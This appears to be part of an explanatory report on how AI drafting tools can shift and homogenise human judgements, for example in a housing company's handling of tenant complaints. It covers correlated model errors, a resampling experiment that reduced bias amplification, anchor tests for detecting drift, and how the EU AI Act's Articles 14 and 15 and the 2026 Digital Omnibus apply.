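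The benefit of using several models depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10% of complaints wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 1% of complaints, so a caseworker could catch most errors by checking the complaints on which the models disagree. If both learned from the same archive, they might share errors on 8% of complaints, and most mistakes would pass unnoticed. Models from different companies can also make similar mistakes because they learned from much the same web pages. Using several models can also be unfair, since two tenants with identical complaints could receive different offers depending on which model drafted the reply.

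Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested keeping older data as a remedy for model collapse. This costs little, although data-protection rules may limit how long a company can keep tenants' letters. But an archive affects the model, not the people who use it, and the standards it reflects may be out of date. Repairing a model after its outputs have become less varied is harder, since steering recovered only a small part of the variety that AI reviewers had lost.

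### Resampling whose judgements people see

People also influence one another, so one possible remedy is to change which colleagues' judgements they see. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues tested this without an AI system.

Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. They earned a bonus for correct answers, and another for every dot of one colour, regardless of their answer. The second bonus gave them no reason to answer differently, but it made them more likely to see the colour they were paid for. Some participants also saw how many people in an earlier group had chosen each colour for the same display. In the main test of the remedy, with 2,464 participants, everyone in each network was paid for the same colour.

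The remedy gives each earlier judgement a weight:

weight = probability of that answer in the whole population / probability of that answer from this person

Suppose a display would lead half of the whole population to answer "green", but people paid for green dots give that answer 60% of the time. Each "green" answer from these people is weighted 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and each "blue" answer 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. If five of eight people answered "green", the weighted share falls from 62.5% to about 53%. The algorithm then uses these weights to draw a new sample and shows it to the next group. Every judgement still comes from someone in the network, and nobody needs to know the right answer.

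| What participants saw | Chose the colour they were paid for | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No one else's answers | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| The earlier group's answers | 56.7% | 63.0% |
| Resampled answers | 54.5% | 62.1% |

Sharing answers made people both more accurate and more biased. Resampling removed most of the added bias without significantly reducing accuracy. It also reduced bias in a third experiment, where answers from more biased people were more likely to reach others. People in that experiment chose the colour they were paid for in 57.6% of judgements without resampling and 54.0% with it.

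The housing company could use a similar method to choose which past decisions new recruits see as examples. But Hardy and colleagues paid participants in some networks for blue and those in others for green, so the whole population was roughly balanced. If every caseworker has read the same drafts, their judgements may all lean the same way, and the company would need judgements from people outside the office to set the target. Hardy and colleagues also caution that their networks were small and simple, and that resampling may work less well on topics tied to people's identities.

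### Whether independence can be restored

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno object to clean training data because the people who produce it may already be influenced. The same objection applies to many of these remedies.

People uninfluenced by AI are hard to find, but some remedies don't need them. A laboratory result doesn't depend on what the radiologist has read. A caseworker who phones the plumber can base her answer on evidence the model didn't supply, even if its drafts have shaped her general view of late repairs. Influence is also a matter of degree. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, only part of the AI's effect persisted once the advice stopped, so the unaided answers were less biased than the assisted ones, though not independent.

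The objection is strongest for questions of value, such as what five weeks without hot water is worth, because a phone call can't settle them. If everyone who might answer has used similar models for years, the company can still compare people with different amounts of exposure, but it can't recover the judgement they would have reached without that exposure. If the company starts anchor tests before it introduces a tool, it at least has a record of that judgement for the cases in the test.

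An opposite objection is that preserving old standards prevents people from improving them. If the original payment rate of 40% was unfair, a company that kept steering its caseworkers back to that rate would preserve the unfairness. A rule against drift might also have stopped new support agents from learning the methods of better colleagues through their AI assistant.

Anchor items detect changes in a company's standards, but someone still has to decide whether to accept each change. The company could collect the complaints on which earlier and later judgements differ and ask an outside panel to choose between them using the original evidence, without telling the panel which judgement came first. If the panel prefers the later judgements, the company can adopt the new standard, record why and start a new baseline. Otherwise, it can retrain its staff or change the tool.

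The Duke study gives some reason to look at criteria as well as overall scores. The researchers' ratings of the same idea varied, but the relative importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. A company might similarly find that caseworkers have become more generous without changing what they consider important. That generosity would be easier to correct than a change in criteria.

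### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias and feedback loops in separate articles, both of which apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, whose text predates the 2026 amendments, the duty to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias applies as appropriate and proportionate, and is aimed especially at systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions.

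Awareness may not be enough, since warnings reduced people's errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments but did not eliminate them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also argues that the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer usually decides how much time a caseworker has for each complaint.

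The European Commission's *Article 15*, cited here in its version from before the amendments, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

Read literally, that duty may not apply to much of the feedback loop. A drafting model that stays fixed for two years, until a newly trained model replaces it, arguably doesn't continue to learn after release. The same could be true of an assistant that retrieves its own old summaries while its underlying model stays the same. Courts and regulators may interpret the article more broadly, but its wording fits continuous learning better than either case.

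High-risk systems fall into two main groups. The first is systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The second is AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The tool that drafts performance reviews could therefore be high-risk, while one that drafts replies about goodwill payments may well not be.

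The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.
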